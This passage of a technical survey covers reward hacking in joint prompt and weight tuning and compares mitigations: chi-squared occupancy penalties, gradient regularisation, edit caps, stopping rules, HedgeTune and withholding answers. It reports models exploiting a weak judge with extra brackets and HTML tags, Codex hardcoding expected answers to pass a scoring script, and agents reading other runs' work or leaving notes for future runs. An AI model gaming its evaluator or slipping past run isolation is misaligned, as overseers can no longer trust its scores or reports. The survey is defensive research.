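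They also searched for token sequences that Starling, a reward model with seven billion parameters, scores very highly. Using the best one they found in 1% of responses would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, at a divergence of more than 13. The search therefore found no sign of the problem in Starling, though no search can cover more than a tiny fraction of the possible sequences.

The theorem doesn't apply to most evaluators used in joint tuning, because a pass-or-fail test or a rating from 1 to 5 can't produce an extreme score. These evaluators can still reward exploits, such as the copied hints in the earlier digit experiment. A team can also cap an unbounded reward, but Kwa and colleagues warn that this may distort the goal. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards has no reason to prefer a large loss to a huge one.

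### Measuring the situations a system reaches

*Correlated Proxies* proposes two changes to the usual penalty. The first is to compare occupancy measures, which describe how often a system reaches each situation and what it does there. For example, an insulin controller might give slightly less insulin than the original at every step, causing the patient's glucose to drift far outside the healthy range. A penalty on individual actions would stay small because each dose barely changes, but a penalty on occupancy would increase because the patient's glucose levels are so different.

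The second change replaces KL with the chi-squared divergence (χ²), which grows with the ratio between new and old probabilities instead of its logarithm. In the first example above, KL is 0.013 and χ² is about 1,000.

The paper proves a guarantee for this distance. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the original policy, and measure both gains in standard deviations under that policy. Then

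true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

With r = 0.6, a proxy gain of 0.9 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.17 standard deviations. If more training raises the proxy gain to 1.5 and the divergence to 4, this lower bound drops to −0.17, so the true reward may have fallen.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs in four simulated environments and one chat task. Higher is better, and numbers are comparable only within a column.

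| | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Gridworld | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | 16.94 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | – |

Both penalties prevented the collapse. Measuring occupancy made the largest difference for glucose control, where the KL penalty produced no improvement. In single-turn chat the two ways of measuring movement are equivalent, so only the switch to chi-squared could help, and it added little. An agent that uses tools over many turns is more like the glucose controller.

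These results use the best strength for each penalty, and finding it requires the true reward. A developer without that reward might choose a worse strength, although chi-squared penalties on occupancy worked well over a wider range of strengths.

### Steering away from steep peaks

Gradient regularisation lets the model move as far as it likes but steers it away from regions where a small change in the weights changes the reward sharply. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that hacks often sit on such narrow peaks, for instance when one odd piece of formatting confuses a judge. Their method maximises

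J − γ‖∇J‖²

where J is the average proxy reward, ∇J is its gradient and γ sets the strength of the penalty. To estimate the effect of the second term, the training program calculates the gradient, shifts the weights slightly along it, calculates the gradient again and compares the two.

They trained small Qwen models on school mathematics problems, using either exact rules or a weak language model judge that could see the correct answer. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved by models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters:

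| | Exact rules, 0.5B | Exact rules, 1.5B | Weak judge, 0.5B | Weak judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

Without a penalty, the models learned to exploit the judge by adding extra brackets and HTML tags. The KL penalty prevented the larger model from collapsing, but it lowered the smaller model's score by eight points when the evaluator was reliable. Gradient regularisation did best in every column. But with the weak judge, it still scored lower than unpenalised training with exact rules, so a better evaluator helped more than any penalty.

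Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method could favor an exploit on a broad, flat peak. Copying a hint that always passes might be such an exploit. Moya and colleagues found that the effect of a similar penalty depended entirely on which accepted responses were correct, and a penalty cannot distinguish correct accepted responses from incorrect ones.

### Distance limits when the prompt changes too

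A KL penalty in weight training usually compares the new and old weights under the same prompt, so it does not penalise changes to the prompt. A prompt search that selects only by score does not penalise them either.

A cap on prompt edits doesn't fill this gap. Wahi points out that one edit can replace a large block of text, and that a limit per round doesn't limit the total. Twenty new words per round add up to 1,000 words after 50 rounds. Even a cap on total length does little to limit changes in behavior. If the line "If unsure, answer yes" raises a model's rate of "yes" answers from 1% to 99%, the KL divergence is about 4.5, which is too large for the earlier bound on the evaluator's errors to be useful.

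Edit caps are still worthwhile because they make changes easier to review and limit how much test-case material can enter the prompt at once. Wahi also recommends recording the cumulative change and any reused evaluation content, and measuring how behavior shifts on a separate set of tasks.

With an open model, a team could apply one penalty to both the prompt search and the weight search, based on the divergence between the new pair of prompt and weights and the original pair. Suppose prompt A scores 0.80 with a divergence of 3 and prompt B scores 0.76 with a divergence of 0.5. If the penalty is β times the divergence and β is 0.02, the penalised scores are 0.74 and 0.75, so the search would keep B.

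This works for prompts but not for every harness. If a new harness adds a tool, the original pair could never have produced a run containing that tool's results, so the divergence over complete runs is infinite. The guarantee in *Correlated Proxies* also fails, because it requires that the original policy could reach every situation the new one reaches. The team would then have to rely on Wahi's separate tasks.

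Resetting the penalty's reference model to the current model in each phase of alternating training also weakens the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues show that i rounds of this, each fully optimising the reward with a penalty of β, give the same result as one round with a penalty of β/i. For example, nine rounds with a penalty of 0.09 are equivalent to one round with a penalty of 0.01. This result assumes a fixed prompt, so it is only a rough guide for joint tuning.

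More movement is not always harmful, though. In the same study, regular resets raised the win rate of a one-billion-parameter summarising model from 62.2% to 78.1%, measured by a separate "gold" reward model. Lowering β alone did not raise the win rate as much. The researchers think the resets help because they allow time for training to settle into flatter regions.

### Stopping in time

Early stopping means ending the search before the true reward falls. It is hard to know when to stop because the tuning score may still be rising when the true reward starts to fall. In Ackermann and colleagues' runs without a penalty, the judge's score kept rising long after the model's accuracy had peaked.

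The adaptive version of WHALE uses only training scores to decide when to stop each phase. Weight training ends when the average reward has not reached a new high for 0.2 of a pass through the data, and harness search ends after two rounds without a new best score. Both phases also have a minimum length. On search questions, the adaptive version reached 52.8% accuracy with half as many model runs as the best fixed schedule, which reached 50.1%. On mathematics, it reached 26.5%, slightly below the best fixed schedule's 28.3%.

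The rule is a good way to divide effort between the two searches, but it doesn't defend against reward hacking. It lengthens a phase for as long as the score keeps improving, and Kim and colleagues report phases of up to 1.16 passes and 13 rounds. If an exploit were driving the improvement, the rule would give the exploit more time.

Limits on each phase don't cap the total either. WHALE's main mathematics run used 5.4 passes through the data and 54 rounds of search over its nine cycles. A team that wants to limit total optimisation has to set a separate limit and count both the training and the search towards it.

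A better stopping rule would score saved pairs of prompt and weights with an independent evaluator and restore the highest-scoring pair. Both parts should be restored together, since nobody has tested the older prompt with the newer weights. But stopping as soon as the score falls can miss later gains. In the earlier example where a better prompt displaced a hack, a team that stopped at the hack would have missed the later rise in true reward to 0.85.

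If these checks decide when the team stops or which version it keeps, the final test needs fresh cases and preferably another evaluator.

### Setting the strength of selection

With best-of-n sampling, a larger n means stronger optimisation. Khalaf and colleagues developed HedgeTune to find the right strength, using a one-time sample of true scores:

1. Generate responses and score each one with both the proxy and an independent measure of true reward.
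2. Convert the proxy scores to percentiles.
3. Calculate the average true reward that each strength of selection would produce.
4. Choose the strength at which this average peaks.

Suppose responses between the 50th and 95th percentiles of proxy score have a true reward of 1, and all others have a true reward of 0. If the system picks the response with the highest proxy score out of n, the average true reward is 0.95ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ. This is 0.45 with one response, 0.75 with four, 0.44 with 16 and 0.08 with 50, so the system should choose from four.

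HedgeTune can also adjust a softer method that picks a response at random but gives higher-scoring ones better odds. In a simulation where the proxy was wrong only for the top 5% of responses, the adjusted soft method achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. When the proxy consistently disagreed with the true reward, the best setting was no selection.

The algorithm searches for a single point where the curve stops rising. The curve can have more than one peak, as shown earlier, so calculating the whole curve from the sample would be safer.

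The calibration applies to one prompt and one set of weights. If later tuning made the worthless top group grow from 5% to 20% of responses, the best number of responses to choose from in the example would fall from four to two, and the average true reward would be only 0.39. Recalibrating keeps selection from making the problem worse, but it can't recover the reward that tuning has lost. Wahi makes the related point that choosing the best of four responses moves the outputs by a KL divergence of at most 0.64, but only relative to the tuned prompt, which may already be far from the original.

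### Restricting what the search sees

A developer can also withhold information that makes cheating easy. Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, tried this on a real problem from an app for memorising the Quran. The program had to identify the verses in an error-filled speech transcript and split the text between them. Two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, each wrote the program in three separate runs. They could edit it, run a fixed scoring script and keep any change that lowered the error. The models' weights stayed the same.

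In the first study, the script scored the program on all 258 recordings and printed the expected verse identifiers whenever the program failed. An empty program has an error of 2.0. Codex reached an average error of 0.007 and Claude Code 0.078, but Codex's final programs contained 39, 19 and 41 hardcoded verse identifiers, while Claude Code's contained none. One Codex program mapped one garbled transcript directly to its answer.

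For the second study, the researchers made four changes together:

- They set aside 107 recordings for a final test.
- They removed the expected answers from the failure reports.
- They told both agents about the test and warned that memorised answers would not help on it.
- They ran each attempt in a fresh copy of the project, with no access to other runs.

After these changes, Codex's final programs contained no hardcoded identifiers. It isn't clear from the study which change was responsible, because they were only tested together. Setting recordings aside probably wasn't enough by itself, since the agents never saw the test results and memorising answers would still have raised their training score. Telling the agents about the test may have discouraged memorising, and removing the answers made it harder.

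The paper concludes that memorisation vanished with "one paragraph of disclosure", but the experiment doesn't fully support that claim. Testing every combination of the four changes would take 16 groups of runs. Askarbekuly and colleagues suggest first varying only what the agents are told.

Over-tuning continued after the hardcoding stopped. Two Codex programs had errors of about 0.008 in training but about 0.08 in the test. Codex still identified and split verses better than Claude Code in the test, with an average error of 0.085 compared with Claude Code's 0.121. Codex's overall average was worse only because one of its programs mistook a recording without recitation for a recitation. The test had two such recordings, so this mistake added 0.5 to that program's error.

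Instructions alone may not prevent information leaks. In early attempts at the second study, a Codex run read another agent's unfinished program through a shared version history, and Claude Code twice saved notes for future runs. The researchers discarded the affected runs and removed the access that had allowed the leaks.

In joint tuning, information about particular cases can also pass between the prompt and the weights, because both searches may use the same cases. Fast-Slow Training runs GEPA on the same problems it uses for the next weight updates. In WHALE's mathematics experiment, the 256 problems for harness search came from the same collection as the weight-training problems, so the two sets probably overlap. If a prompt contains answers to particular problems, weight training on those problems rewards the model for using those answers.

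Giving each search its own cases would stop this if the prompt writer can't read logs from the weight-training cases. Separate cases wouldn't stop an exploit that works on any input, such as a phrase the judge always scores highly.

### What the limits cost

Gradient regularisation adds little computing time. In one of Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, it increased the time for a weight update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but generating the responses took 7.4 seconds, so the whole step became about 1% longer. A penalty on occupancy takes more work because the developer has to train a second network to estimate the distance. HedgeTune needs little computing but requires true scores for a sample of responses, which may mean paying experts.

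The lost performance can be much larger. In *Correlated Proxies*, the chi-squared penalty on occupancy achieved about 85% of the improvement available from training on the true reward in the traffic and glucose simulations. In the pandemic simulation it prevented a disaster but achieved only 11% of the available improvement.

A search budget can also be too small to achieve anything. *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (Nguyen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) divided an agent's prompt into four sections and used a GEPA-style search to improve each one. Splitting 64 model runs equally gave each section 16, which was too few to test and accept a change, so all four sections stayed the same. Spending 32 runs on only the self-correction section raised success on household tasks from 64.2% to 76.1%.

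The size of that gain is uncertain, because the researchers picked the best section using the same 134 test tasks, and a second search on it with 64 runs gained 8.2 points instead of 11.9. But the result suggests that a team should not split a small budget evenly between prompt and weight tuning without checking that each half is enough for its search to make progress.

Askarbekuly and colleagues' experiment can't show how much the information limits reduced performance, because the first study had no separate test. The agents could evidently do well without seeing the expected answers in failure reports. In the second study, the best program had a test error of 0.079, compared with 0.760 for the app's existing hand-built system, which its developers had not designed for this score. Withholding all written feedback would probably reduce performance more, since GEPA relies on it to learn from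 few runs. A failure report can include the input and the program's answer without revealing the correct one.
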